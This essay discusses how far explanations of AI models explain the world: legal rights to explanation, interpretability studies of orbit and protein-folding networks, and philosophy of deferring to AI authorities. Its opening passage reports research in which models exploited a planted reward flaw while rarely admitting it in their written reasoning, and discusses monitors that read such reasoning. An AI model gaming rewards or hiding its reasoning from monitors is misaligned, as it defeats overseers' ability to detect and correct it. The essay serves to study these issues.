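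Reasoning that a model writes before it answers might be more trustworthy, since the model can use what it has written. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, tested this on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1. They asked each model multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thought the answer was A. If a model chose the suggested answer only when given the hint, the hint had very probably made the difference. In these cases, Claude's written reasoning mentioned the hint 25 per cent of the time on average, and R1's 39 per cent.

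The researchers also trained a model on tasks with a planted flaw that let it earn full marks by choosing a wrong answer. The model learned to exploit the flaw in more than 99 per cent of cases, but in five of the six sets of tasks it mentioned this in its written reasoning less than 2 per cent of the time. In those five sets, anyone relying on the written reasoning to detect the cheating would have missed almost all of it.

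These hints were easy to use, however, because a model can adopt a professor's opinion without working anything out. The evaluator METR argued later in 2025 that written reasoning is much more revealing when a task is too hard for the model to solve without writing. In METR's version of the experiment, the models had to work to extract the answer from the hint, and their reasoning nearly always showed this work. A monitor may therefore detect complicated misconduct much more reliably than the figure of 25 per cent suggests.

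This defence gets weaker as models learn to solve more problems without writing out their reasoning. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models, and that OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Lindsey gives the concern about written reasoning as one reason for the team's new priorities, since methods that read activations do not depend on what a model writes.

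### Errors, appeals and the law

An explanation of a model can be useful even when it is incomplete. If the loan applicant learns that her debt counted heavily, and the bank has recorded €12,000 when she owes €6,000, she knows what to correct. A hospital that learns its network reacts to a smudge from one scanner can stop using the network. An auditor who finds that a model behaves well because it has detected a test knows that the result may not show how the model behaves outside tests. Each of them can compare the explanation with something they already know, such as how much the applicant owes or that a smudge is not a tumour.

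The law also treats explanations as a means of finding and challenging mistakes. *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper from the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues that people cannot contest a decision, or detect discrimination in it, if they do not know how the company reached it. The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, already gives them some help. In Dun & Bradstreet Austria, an algorithm had rated a woman as financially unreliable when she wanted a phone contract. The company refused to explain the rating, citing trade secrets among other defences. The Court of Justice ruled that it had to explain the procedure and principles behind her result in a form she could understand. The court said that a complex formula would not be enough, but that a counterfactual explanation, which would tell her how different data would have changed the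 result, might be.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act creates a further right, and Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives its current text. The right applies when an organisation bases a decision on output from a high-risk system listed in Annex III, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on a person who considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. That person can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. Annex III includes systems for credit scoring, recruitment, marking exams and pricing life and health insurance, as well as many that police and border authorities use. It also includes safety components of critical infrastructure, such as the water supply, but the right does not extend to them.

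Article 86 applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right, so a GDPR right to an explanation takes precedence. The GDPR's rules on automated decisions mainly cover those made without human involvement, so the new right should matter most when a manager or official decides with a system's help.

The amended Act does not make it entirely clear when the right takes effect. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* gives 2 August 2026, when the Act as a whole began to apply, and FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) confirms that the amendments of July 2026 did not change that general date. But the amendments postponed until 2 December 2027 the rules that classify the systems in Annex III as high-risk. The amending regulation, which is on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, attributes the delay to late technical standards and the slow establishment of national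 authorities. Since Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, it may already be in force but have nothing to apply to until December 2027.

Either way, it is a right to learn how an organisation reached a decision, and it does not oblige a bank to show that the applicant would have defaulted. An explanation of a single decision can hardly reveal whether a company trained its system on biased data or failed to validate it properly, though BEUC hopes that explanations will do this too. If the model is wrong about what a low income means for repayment, the applicant will see only that her low income counted against her, which is true. To discover the mistake, somebody would have to compare the scores of many borrowers with what they later repaid.

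### A faithful explanation of a false belief

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a real case of this kind from the 1990s. Researchers had trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could treat the others at home. One model was a list of readable rules, including a rule that patients with asthma were at lower risk. This was true in the data because hospitals had sent these patients straight to intensive care, where treatment saved many of them. If hospitals had used the rule to decide whom to send home, patients with asthma could have died.

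The rule described the model perfectly, and doctors noticed the problem because they could read the rule and knew about asthma. The researchers also had a neural network that predicted more accurately, but they decided not to use it on patients because it might have learned the same thing about asthma, and similar things that nobody would notice.

Now suppose nobody knows enough to object to a model's answer. A language model trained only on medical books from before 1850 would probably answer that cholera spreads through foul air, as most doctors then believed. Suppose also that interpretability research has succeeded completely, so that the model is not opaque to researchers in any respect that matters. They can identify its features for marshes, stench and disease, trace every step from these to its answer, and predict its answer to any other question about cholera.

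They would learn from all this why the model gives its answer, but not how cholera spreads, which is mainly through contaminated water. To find that out, they would have to do something like what the physician John Snow did in London in 1854, when he compared deaths in houses supplied by different water companies. Most doctors of the time could have read the complete explanation of the model without finding anything wrong with it.

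## When does explaining a model explain the world?

The rule about asthma in the pneumonia study was dangerous as medical advice, but an administrator could have used the model to learn accurately how patients with asthma had fared in those hospitals. The rule misleads only someone who wants to know what would happen if hospitals sent such patients home.

In a made-up example, 5 per cent of the patients with asthma died, compared with 10 per cent of the others, but 25 per cent of those with asthma would have died if sent home. A perfect model of the records would reproduce the first two figures but not the third, because hospitals had not sent these patients home. Statisticians write P(death | asthma) for the risk to patients with asthma as hospitals actually treated them, and P(death | asthma, do(home)) for the risk if somebody sent them home. Training on the records gives an estimate of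 the first risk. To estimate the second, researchers also need assumptions about what causes what.

Timo Freiesleben and colleagues argue that scientists can still learn about the world from a model whose inner workings they cannot interpret. They first have to state their question precisely, check that an ideal model of the data would answer it, and estimate how far the actual model may be off. No single number inside the model needs to represent anything, because the model as a whole approximates the outcome to expect from given inputs. A hospital could use this method to learn how the risk of death varied with age and asthma together, but it would not yet know why.

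### Link uncertainty

Sullivan (2022), in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, argues that the main obstacle to understanding a phenomenon through a model is link uncertainty, a lack of evidence that what the model has picked up corresponds to what produces the phenomenon. She considers this a greater obstacle than the model's opacity.

Her first example is a simple model of segregation. In 1971 Thomas Schelling put two kinds of coins on a checkerboard to represent people of different races. If fewer than 30 per cent of a coin's neighbours are of its own kind, it moves to the nearest free square. After enough moves the board is segregated. Schelling had shown that mild preferences could segregate a city without any racist institutions, but not that they had done so anywhere. Researchers tested this on real cities only about twenty years later, and found limited support. Until then,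 people understood how the model worked but lacked the evidence about cities.

Schelling's model also gives the same explanation whether someone runs it with coins or on a computer, and whatever the programming language. Sullivan concludes that people can be ignorant of a good deal about how a model works and still learn from it. But she adds that the model would explain nothing if all anyone knew was that mixed boards go in and segregated boards come out.

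She then compares three neural networks that are about equally opaque. One classifies photographs of moles as cancerous or healthy, and its makers reported that it outperformed dermatologists. Doctors already have extensive evidence linking a mole's appearance to cancer, so Sullivan thinks the network can help them understand why they should remove a particular mole.

Another network, Deep Patient, predicts diseases from medical records. Researchers at Mount Sinai trained it on about 700,000 patients and tested it on 78 conditions, including schizophrenia, which doctors find hard to predict. It was 15 per cent more accurate than earlier methods, but it did badly on uncomplicated diabetes, which should have been easy. The researchers suspected that this was because doctors test for diabetes at routine check-ups, so having had the test doesn't distinguish patients who will develop it from those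 who won't. If so, the network was partly tracking doctors' decisions to order tests, and its success with other diseases may depend as much on doctors' behaviour as on patients' illnesses. In Sullivan's view, the network shows that such predictions are possible and suggests correlations to investigate, but does not explain why anyone falls ill.

The last network guessed people's sexual orientation from photographs on dating sites. Given five pictures of each person, it could tell which of two people was gay 91 per cent of the time for men and 83 per cent for women. Its makers took this as support for a theory that hormones before birth influence both orientation and the shape of the face. But they also noted that the network relied on things like grooming and the conventions of profile pictures, which have nothing to do with those hormones. The link between the network and the theory was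 therefore very weak, however accurate the guesses were.

These cases make it plausible that evidence about the world matters more than further detail about the model. But opacity still matters, because people often have to reduce it before they can look for the right evidence. Sullivan could question the last network's support for the hormone theory partly because its makers had some idea of what it was using. Similarly, the evidence that cancerous moles look different does not show that the first network reacts to those differences, since it might react to the ruler that dermatologists often lay beside a worrying mole. Sullivan allows for this to some extent. She thinks that researchers need a general idea of what a network relies on, and that methods which highlight the important parts of an image can provide it. On this fairly moderate view, people need to know what the link is supposed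 to connect, but not everything about the model.

### What the numbers stand for

The philosopher Florian Boge is less hopeful. When a physicist describes a weight on a spring by the equation

m d²x/dt² = −kx

every symbol has a meaning before she does any calculation. The weight's mass is m, its distance from the resting point is x, and k is the stiffness of the spring. If she fits the equation to measurements and k comes out high, she has learned that the spring is stiff. Engineers could also train a network to predict where the weight will be. But nobody assigns meanings to the network's adjustable numbers, so if one of them comes out at 0.7, she has learned nothing about the spring.

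Boge thinks this makes a trained network an instrument for prediction that explains nothing by itself. Beisbart, in *Digging deeper with deep learning?*, summarises three steps by which Boge thinks scientists could still use the network to understand the world. They have to understand what the inputs and outputs mean, establish what the trained network represents, and connect this to the mechanisms at work. A network may lead to a discovery long before anyone can take the second and third steps, and Boge thinks deep learning could create an unprecedented gap between discovery and explanation. The physicists who searched for unusual jets at the Large Hadron Collider would have faced such a gap if they had found any.

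Beisbart broadly agrees but adds that scientists also have to show that the network uses the quantity, since a network might contain a quantity that appears in the true explanation and still make its predictions in some other way. Researchers tested for this use when they replaced the features for Texas with those for California. Beisbart also thinks Boge pays too little attention to the scientists. To understand why something happened, a person needs an explanation that is largely correct, a good reason to accept it, and the ability to reason with it about other cases.

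Someone who merely runs a successful network usually lacks all of these. Beisbart's example is a network that predicts the weather. Its forecast of a storm amounts to a short argument: today's temperature and pressure have certain values, and tomorrow's weather depends on them in the way the network calculates, so there will be a storm. The second premise may be true, and it may even consist of laws of physics in an unrecognizable form, but a forecaster who has only trained and run the network cannot tell. By contrast, programmers write the Navier–Stokes equations into a conventional weather simulation, and these equations describe how fluids move and explain many other things.

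After running the network thousands of times, the forecaster might learn intuitively which pressure patterns tend to bring storms. Beisbart accepts that this would give her some practical grasp of how the parts of the weather are related. But he denies that she would understand why this storm occurred, because her skill would not be based on any explanation.

Scientists know that some networks contain an explanation. In 2023 Pablo Lemos and colleagues trained a network on the orbits of bodies in the solar system, then used a program to search for a formula matching what it had learned, and got Newton's law of gravitation. But they had built the network so that certain parts represented forces between two bodies, and had assumed Newton's second and third laws. Beisbart calls this "explanation in, explanation out". It was still an achievement, since the network had to learn the masses and the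 law together.

Scientists can also use a model in place of an experiment. In a study that Beisbart discusses, researchers trained a model on the Earth's temperature and the factors that warm or cool it. The model reproduced the observed warming when they included the human contribution, but not when they left it out. This supports the conclusion that people caused at least part of the warming, if the model is right about a world without emissions, which nobody has measured.

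### Predicting orbits

Beisbart thinks a network's success could be a good reason to believe it had found the underlying laws if it predicted extremely well across a very broad range of phenomena. Otherwise its success would be a remarkable coincidence. But Beisbart thinks present networks are too specialised for this argument. Planetary orbits are a good test because the laws are known and people have already gone from predicting the orbits to explaining them. Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which was enough to predict their positions. Newton later explained the ellipses by a force that also acts on tides and falling apples.

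In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues trained a network of the kind used for language models on ten million simulated solar systems. The data listed each planet's position at intervals of a week or six months, and the network learned to predict the next position. On systems it had not seen, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99 per cent of the variation.

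The researchers then tested whether the network had learned anything like Newton's mechanics, in which the masses, relative positions and velocities of the bodies determine what happens next. They reasoned that people show how they think about a subject when they generalise from a few examples. A physicist who sees a few values of an unfamiliar quantity will try to relate it to masses, distances and speeds. The researchers therefore created 100 small datasets in which the answer depended on these quantities in a simple way, and briefly trained a separate copy of the network on each. The copies often gave similar answers for systems in very different states, and different answers for systems in nearly the same state.

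They also gave the network some actual forces to learn from. According to Newton, the force between a planet and its sun is

F = G m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. After further training on the correct forces at 1 per cent of the points along the orbits in our own solar system, the network predicted the rest poorly. The researchers repeated the exercise with thousands of simulated systems and had a program search for the formula that best matched the network's answers. Five samples of systems produced five formulas, none of them Newton's. In one, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), so that distance made no difference at all.

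The network could not have worked out a planet's mass from a list of positions, because a planet's own mass hardly affects its orbit. To allow for this, the researchers included in the training data the forces at two points in every test system. Within a system only the distance changes, so those two values should have been enough to get the others right. A much simpler method, which received the true masses, positions and velocities, led the program to Newton's law all five times. The strange formulas show only that the network's answers did not follow a single law. They should not be read as the network's own theory of gravity, since the program would have returned some formula for almost any set of numbers.

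Networks trained on the board game Othello hint at what such models may learn instead. Their moves were legal more than 99 per cent of the time. But when Vafa and colleagues trained them further to reconstruct the board, they often got it wrong in ways that left the legal moves unchanged. The networks had apparently learned only as much about the board as they needed to continue the game. In a small test, the researchers also gave three language models of the time a list of positions and the forces at a few of them, without saying that these numbers were forces, and asked for the missing values. The results were mostly poor, although Newton's law had no doubt appeared many times in the models' training data.

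### Kepler or Newton

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) qualifies these results by tracing part of the failure to the way the first network received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated each bin as a separate word, so at the start of training the network had no information that bin 3,000 lies next to bin 3,001. Because it learned the bins' relative positions only roughly, it could hardly calculate distances, let alone forces that depend on them.

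Liu and colleagues instead fed in the coordinates as ordinary numbers, and added some noise during training so that small errors would not build up. They also varied how many past positions the network could use. Newton's mechanics needs only two. If **r**ₜ is a planet's position now and **r**ₜ₋₁ its position a moment ago, its next position is approximately

**r**ₜ₊₁ ≈ 2**r**ₜ − **r**ₜ₋₁ + **a**ₜ(Δt)²

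where Δt is the time between positions and **a**ₜ is the acceleration due to the sun's gravity. The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the last one bends it towards the sun.

The researchers then checked how accurately a simple formula could read different quantities off the network's activations. A score of 1 would be perfect.

| | Network using 2 past positions | Network using 100 past positions |
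|---|---|---|
| Gravitational force | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| Shape of the ellipse | about 0.9 | 0.998 |
| Errors in predicting orbits | larger | smaller |

The network with a short memory calculated something very close to Newton's force. The one with a long memory apparently fitted an ellipse to the past positions and continued the curve, as Kepler might have done. It predicted better because a curve fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise.

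So networks of this type can represent Newton's forces, and it would be wrong to conclude from the first study that they cannot. But the second study does not show that they will find an explanation by themselves. The researchers chose a memory of two positions and looked for forces because they already knew Newton's mechanics. They also tested what they could read off the activations, which may not be what the network uses, and did not repeat the earlier test of whether the network can apply what it has learned to a new task.

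The comparison is strong evidence against inferring an explanation from accuracy, since the more accurate network had the less explanatory model. Kepler's ellipses are correct and sufficient for many purposes, but not for every question. If the sun suddenly lost half its mass, a curve fitted to a planet's past positions would continue around the old ellipse, while Newton's law implies that a planet on a circular orbit would fly off and never come back.

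### AlphaFold and folding

Biologists sometimes use "protein folding" for two different problems. One is predicting a protein's final shape from its sequence of amino acids, the small molecules that make up the chain. The other is explaining how and why the chain folds into that shape. AlphaFold succeeded at the first problem.

Outeiral, Nissley and Deane (2022), in *Current structure predictors are not learning the physics of protein folding*, tested whether programs that predict a protein's final shape also reveal how it folds. Most of these programs arrive at a shape gradually, so the researchers compared the intermediate shapes with laboratory data on 170 proteins, some of which fold in a single step and others through a stable halfway stage. The seven programs for which the researchers had many runs distinguished the two kinds better than chance, but none did better than a rule based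 only on chain length. AlphaFold 2, for which they had only one run per protein, was right about 61 per cent of the time, compared with 66 per cent for the rule.

This shows that the steps in AlphaFold's calculation are a poor guide to the steps in nature. AlphaFold may still have learned something about why proteins have the shapes they do, because a program could be right about which shape is most stable without having any information about how the protein reaches it. *State-of-the-Art Estimation of Protein Model Accuracy Using AlphaFold* (Roney and Ovchinnikov, 2022) found evidence that it has. Biochemists have long held that a protein settles into a shape with low energy. Roney and Ovchinnikov gave AlphaFold the sequences of 133 proteins together with thousands of candidate shapes, ranging from nearly right to badly wrong. AlphaFold's confidence ranked the candidates with an average correlation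 of 0.925 with their true quality, compared with 0.760 for an energy formula that scientists had designed by hand.

For this test the researchers withheld the sequences of related proteins, which AlphaFold normally depends on. If two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a mutation in one often goes with a mutation in the other, so comparing relatives shows which parts are probably close together. Without either these sequences or a candidate shape, AlphaFold's predictions were poor. Roney and Ovchinnikov suggest that AlphaFold uses the relatives to find roughly the right shape, then refines it with something like an energy function, though not one that measures energy in the literal physical sense. A real protein folds without any information about its relatives, so even if their suggestion is right, AlphaFold finds the shape in a different way from the protein.

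AlphaFold can also be right when a cause is missing from its input. Some proteins fold only around a haem, the iron-bearing group that carries oxygen in blood. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold*, the paper presenting the system, reports that AlphaFold can predict their shapes without the haem in its input. The paper explains that AlphaFold generally learns to produce the shape most likely to appear in the Protein Data Bank, the public archive of known structures. The archive contains such proteins in their folded form, so AlphaFold can predict the haem's effect on their shape without representing the haem.

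In *Two Stages of Folding*, Lu, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026) have since looked inside three similar programs, one of them a close copy of AlphaFold 2. They focused on two common shapes: the helix, which is a coil, and the hairpin, in which the chain turns back so that two strands lie side by side. When they copied activations from a protein with one of these shapes into the calculation for a protein with the other, the predicted shape changed to match in about 40 per cent of roughly 10,000 attempts. The result depended on when in the calculation they copied the activations. Early on, the programs mainly pass on chemical information, such as which amino acids carry an electric charge, and later they work out distances.

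The researchers then altered the information about charge without changing the protein's sequence. When they made two neighbouring helices look oppositely charged, the programs often predicted a hairpin instead. When they gave both strands of a hairpin the same charge, the strands moved about 10 ångströms further apart, as expected if like charges repel. Random changes of the same size had weaker effects. These experiments show that the programs use something that behaves like electric charge, and chemists know independently that opposite charges help hold real hairpins together.

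This comes closest to completing Boge's three steps for protein folding. But it explains only a small part of folding, one that chemists already understood, which is how the researchers knew to look for it. Lu and colleagues did not test in a laboratory whether real proteins would take the altered shapes. They propose comparing the programs' responses with measurements on proteins whose shape changes with acidity, including one that the influenza virus uses. Other researchers apply sparse autoencoders to the same kind of program to look for features without deciding in advance what they should be. One such paper, *Structure, Not Sequence* (2026), still describes folding models as black boxes that lack scientifically reliable explanations.

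AlphaFold has given biologists the probable shapes of many proteins, and these shapes help to explain other things, such as why a drug binds to one protein and not another. But *The Epistemology of AI-driven Science* points out that AlphaFold's more than 200 million predicted structures have not led scientists to a general principle of how proteins fold. Studying the inner workings of the programs has not led them to one so far either.

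### Three grades of superior account

An explanation of a model also explains the world only if four conditions hold. First, it must describe what the model relies on in terms that refer to something outside the model, such as electric charge, and not just to a part of the model, such as unit 512. Second, the model must actually use this feature, which researchers can test by changing it. Third, there must be evidence from outside the model that the feature helps to produce the phenomenon in the circumstances people are asking about. The asthma rule met the first two conditions but failed the third. Fourth, someone must be able to use the explanation to work out what would happen in other cases.

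The third condition is usually the hardest, and interpretability research cannot meet it alone. A researcher who studies only the network can establish that charge is important to the network's outputs. To find out whether charge is important in proteins, someone has to change an amino acid in a real protein and see what happens.

When people worry that an AI system has a better account of something than they do, they may mean any of three things.

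| Grade | What the system has | What would show it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate prediction | Better answers than people can get | Checking its answers against the facts | Vafa and colleagues' network on orbits |
| Correct internal model | Internal quantities that match real ones, and on which its answers depend | Changing those quantities, and comparing them with measurements | Charge in protein programs, in part |
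| Explanatory theory | An account of why things happen that also covers new kinds of cases | Deriving results that nobody trained it to predict, and testing them | Newton's mechanics |

A system can reach the first grade without the second, as the first orbit network probably did. Reaching the second does not guarantee the third. A network might represent and use the charge on every amino acid correctly, but a protein's shape might depend on so many interactions that no scientist would call a description of them a theory. A complete explanation of the model would then be a list of true facts about one protein after another.

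A higher grade does not always bring better predictions either. Neural networks have forecast the weather more accurately than conventional simulations, although only the simulations are known to contain the equations that explain why storms form.

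## What would make an AI an epistemic authority?

A forecaster reads the charts and expects rain tomorrow, but a neural network with a better record predicts a dry day. She could adopt the network's forecast and set her own reasoning aside, or she could weigh the forecast as strong evidence alongside the charts. Humphreys called some machines superior epistemic authorities without saying what would make them so, or how much weight their users should give them. Philosophers have mostly asked these questions about human authorities, since people face the same choice whenever a doctor or a more experienced colleague contradicts them.

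The view that she should set her own reasoning aside goes back to the legal philosopher Joseph Raz, who wrote mainly about political authority. Linda Zagzebski developed it into a theory of belief in *Epistemic Authority* (2012). One of her examples is a driver who stops at a red light because the law requires it. The driver may be in a hurry and may worry about a fine, but if she accepts the law's authority, she does not weigh these things when deciding to stop, even though she still knows she is in a hurry.

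For Zagzebski, an epistemic authority is roughly someone who does what I would do if I were better at getting the truth. I should take a person as an authority if I judge, as carefully and honestly as I can, that I am more likely to get the truth by believing what she believes than by working it out myself. Zagzebski thinks preemption follows, meaning that the authority's belief gives me a reason to believe the same thing, and this reason "replaces my other reasons" instead of being added to them.

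The main argument for preemption is about track records. Suppose I know that an authority makes fewer mistakes than I do on certain questions, but I still form my own view first and then give the authority's answer some extra weight. Raz argued that my error rate falls to the authority's in the cases where this leads me to adopt the authority's answer, but stays as high as before in the cases where I keep a different one. I would therefore do best to adopt the authority's answer every time.

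Zagzebski supports this with experiments, which Lackey (2018) describes in *Experts and Peer Disagreement*. A green light flashes 75 per cent of the time and a red one the rest, and the task is to predict the next flash. People tend to guess green 75 per cent of the time. If the order is random, this makes them right only 62.5 per cent of the time (0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25). Rats always choose green and are right 75 per cent of the time.

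### Authorities and advisors

Lackey thinks people should never treat experts in this way. At a trial, the prosecution and the defence may each call an expert, and the jurors weigh what both say along with the other evidence. If an expert's word replaced the jurors' own reasoning, there would be little point in having jurors. She sees an expert as an advisor whose testimony is one piece of evidence among others. Philosophers call this a total-evidence view.

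One of Lackey's objections concerns absurd advice. Zagzebski had considered a doctor who tells a patient to take 4,000 pills an hour for the rest of his life. She answered that the patient would trust the doctor less than his own belief that this is too many pills, so the doctor would no longer be an authority for him. Lackey replies that the patient can recognise the advice as absurd only by comparing it with other things he knows, and that preemption rules out exactly this kind of weighing. He would have the same difficulty if two authorities contradicted each other.

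Lackey also finds gaps in the track-record argument. Someone who always follows an authority need not discard her own reasons. She could keep them and give the same answers, as long as the authority's word always outweighed them. There are also better policies than always following, such as following the authority except when you know it is wrong. People often have other relevant information, though Raz assumed none was available.

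Jäger (2022), in the handbook chapter *Epistemic Authority*, takes an example from the philosopher J. M. Bocheński, who once trained as a pilot. Bocheński calculated that he should cross a certain point at 9,500 feet. His instructor, who knew the flight by heart, called this nonsense, told him 5,500 feet was enough and gave him a different route. When Bocheński asked why, the instructor got into his plane and took off. Bocheński eventually followed. Some defenders of preemption say that a layperson should generally assume that the authority has already considered the layperson's reasons. Jäger doubts this, and nothing in the story suggests that the instructor knew Bocheński's reasons.

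The instructor may have been perfectly reliable, but he explained nothing, and Lackey uses a medical case to show why that matters. Matilda, an oncologist, is away when a patient's test results arrive. A competent colleague reads them and tells her only that the diagnosis is pancreatic cancer, which she passes on to the patient. Lackey accepts that Matilda may know the diagnosis, since it is correct and came from a reliable source. But if the patient asks what the scan showed or whether it could be something else, Matilda can't answer. Lackey concludes that knowing the answer is not enough and that an expert must also be able to respond to questions and challenges.

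A doctor who passes on an opaque network's output is in much the same position as Matilda, except that Matilda could call her colleague to ask about what she was told.

Jäger adds that authority is always relative to what a person wants to gain. A teacher usually wants pupils to see where their reasoning went wrong, which they cannot do if they simply replace it with the teacher's conclusion. Some authorities are good at fostering this understanding, while others can only supply correct answers. Kerasidou and Kerasidou, in *Epistemic authority and medical AI*, likewise ask which epistemic goods a medical system can offer. A system could be an authority on which patients will fall ill without being an authority on why.

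### What a disagreement is worth

Suppose that an AI answers a certain kind of yes-or-no question correctly 95 per cent of the time and you do so 70 per cent of the time. Suppose also that your errors are independent, so that you are no more likely to be wrong when the AI is wrong. The possible outcomes then have these probabilities:

| | You are right | You are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **The AI is right** | 0.665 | 0.285 |
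| **The AI is wrong** | 0.035 | 0.015 |

You disagree with the AI in 32 per cent of cases (0.285 + 0.035). The AI is right in about 89 per cent of those cases (0.285/0.32) and in about 98 per cent of the cases where you agree (0.665/0.68). Under preemption, you ignore your own answer and so give the AI's answer a 95 per cent chance of being right in both cases. That figure is correct on average, but too high when you disagree and too low when you agree.

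On both views, you should still give the AI's answer. Raz was right about this, because if you stuck to your own in a quarter of the disagreements, without special reason for choosing those, your accuracy would drop from 95 per cent to about 89. The views differ over how confident you should be, which matters when another decision depends on it. A surgeon who will operate only if she is at least 90 per cent sure of a diagnosis should go ahead if she agrees with the AI but order another test if she disagrees, whereas preemption implies that she should operate either way.

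The figures also illustrate Lackey's better policies. Suppose that on one question in ten you have unusually good information, so that you are right 99 per cent of the time, and that you know which questions these are. If you rely on your own judgement for these questions and follow the AI on the rest, your accuracy rises only slightly, from 95 to 95.4 per cent. But when you and the AI disagree on one of these questions, the AI has only about a 16 per cent chance of being right.

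Several weak opinions can also outweigh a strong one. If three people who are each right 70 per cent of the time all contradict the AI, and everyone's errors are independent, the AI is still right about 60 per cent of the time. If a fourth equally reliable person also contradicts it, that falls to 39 per cent.

However, your errors and the AI's are often not independent. A language model learns largely from what people have written, so you and the model may have picked up the same mistakes from the same books. The next table keeps the accuracies at 95 and 70 per cent and changes only how often you are wrong when the AI is wrong.

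| When the AI is wrong, you are also wrong | AI right if you agree | AI right if you disagree |
|---|---|---|
| 30% of the time (independent errors) | 98% | 89% |
| About 72% of the time | 95% | 95% |
| Always | 93% | 100% |

In the bottom row, you never catch the AI's mistakes. Every time you disagree with it, you are wrong, and your agreement is slight evidence against its answer, because all its errors are among the answers you agree with.

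Preemption is exactly right in the middle row, where you agree with the AI about 72 per cent of the time whether it is right or wrong, so your agreement is no evidence either way. This makes precise the assumption that an authority has already taken your reasons into account. Whether the assumption holds depends on the person and the system, and anyone could check it against past cases for questions with known answers. Preemption is therefore a good rule for some users of some systems but not for others, which counts against treating it as part of what authority means.

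You may also not know whether a question belongs to the domain in which the AI's record was established. Suppose that eight in ten of your questions do, and that on the other two the AI does no better than a coin toss, while you are right 70 per cent of the time on both kinds. If you cannot tell which questions are which, following the AI makes you right 86 per cent of the time. The AI is right 93 per cent of the time when you agree with it, but only 72 per cent when you disagree. Disagreement also raises the chance that the question is outside the domain from 20 to 28 per cent.

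If you could recognise the boundary, you would follow the AI inside it and your own judgement outside it, and be right 90 per cent of the time instead of 86. If more than five in nine of your questions lay outside it and you could not tell which ones, you would do better to ignore the AI.

Human authorities raise this problem too. *Expert Authority and Its Assessment* argues that identifying an expert is a different task from working out when that expert's judgement has authority. A cardiologist will often help with the second task by saying that a question is one for a neurologist, whereas a network trained on scans of adults will usually return a result for a child's scan just as it would for an adult's.

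### Can a machine be an authority?

Most definitions require an epistemic authority to tell people things, and telling requires an intention to communicate. If AI systems have no intentions or beliefs, they cannot be authorities in this sense, however accurate they are. The philosopher Rico Hauswald argues in *Artificial Epistemic Authorities* (2025) for changing the definition. According to Bell's *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays* (2026), Hauswald starts from deference and finds that people already defer to things that do not testify or have no beliefs. A sailor who trusts a depth sounder over her own guess seems to be an example. Hauswald's revised concept includes AI systems as well as people.

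Bell thinks new definitions do little to settle when people should rely on AI. He proposes keeping the old ones and reasoning about a system as if it were a human informant, while checking that the two are alike in the ways that matter to the argument. This is sensible advice, but it doesn't undermine Hauswald's main point. Users' reason to defer to the AI comes from the probabilities above, which are the same whether or not it believes anything.

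Jäger accepts that instruments and theories can have authority, but considers the authority of people more fundamental because people make the instruments and theories. This reasoning fits a tide table, but it fits less well when a network has picked up a pattern that its makers did not know about.

Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, agrees that some AI systems can be authorities but rejects preemption, because he thinks the usual objections to it are stronger when the authority is an AI. Users may assume that a system with an impressive record has already taken into account everything they know. AI systems may also shape what people read and believe without their noticing, which makes it hard for those who rely on a bad system to discover that it is bad. A doctor who replaces her own reasons with an opaque verdict also gets no new reasons in return.

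His alternative is to treat the system's output as a weighty reason alongside the user's own. In practice, users should defer by default, but hold back or reconsider if

- the question lies outside the domain in which people have validated the system,
- there is evidence of bias or recurring errors,
- a comparably reliable person or system disagrees, or
- they have a reason of their own that the system plausibly did not take into account.

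These are good grounds for caution, and the first and last correspond to cases worked out above. But the rule is closer to preemption than Lange's description suggests. Under the rule, users defer whenever none of the four conditions holds. Their own opinion then plays no part, although it could still make the difference between 89 and 98 per cent. The condition about domains also helps only people who can tell when they have left a domain.

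Lange sees two further benefits. Doctors who have to watch for these conditions must stay in practice, so their skills are less likely to fade. The conditions also provide a reason for human oversight that does not depend on moral or political values. The strength of this reason depends on how people's errors relate to the system's. Even a conscientious person can only do harm by overruling the AI if she is always wrong when it is wrong.

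Some arguments about AI authority rest on the limits of earlier systems. Lange writes that AI systems do not hesitate, doubt themselves or show their reasoning, and cites a 2024 survey for the claim that they still struggle with competition-level mathematics. Two years later, Claude helped to find the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Language models' outputs now include long chains of reasoning and, often, statements of uncertainty. A version of Lange's worry still applies, because that reasoning can leave out what actually produced an answer, and its signs of care or doubt may mislead users.

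*Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that generative systems lack internal means of checking claims or maintaining beliefs, so plausible language takes the place of judgement. This is a fair description of a chatbot that answers immediately from what it learned in training, but it fits a system that writes a proof, runs it through Lean and revises it until every step passes much less well. Although the checking then happens in Lean and not in the model, a user relies on the two together, just as she relies on an accountant together with the accountant's software. The argument is still quite strong where no such check exists, as with much medical or historical advice.

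Ferrario, Facchini and Termine (2024), in *Experts or Authorities?*, deny that an AI system can be an expert. They argue that these systems lack the relation to understanding that expertise requires and do not display the necessary intellectual abilities. According to *New Publication*, a notice from the University of Zurich's Institute of Biomedical Ethics and History of Medicine, the argument covers large language models and allows AI at most a weak authority in certain contexts. For Ferrario and colleagues, the real expert is a hybrid of person and machine, formed when someone successfully makes the system part of her own thinking. This hybrid can also be an authority.

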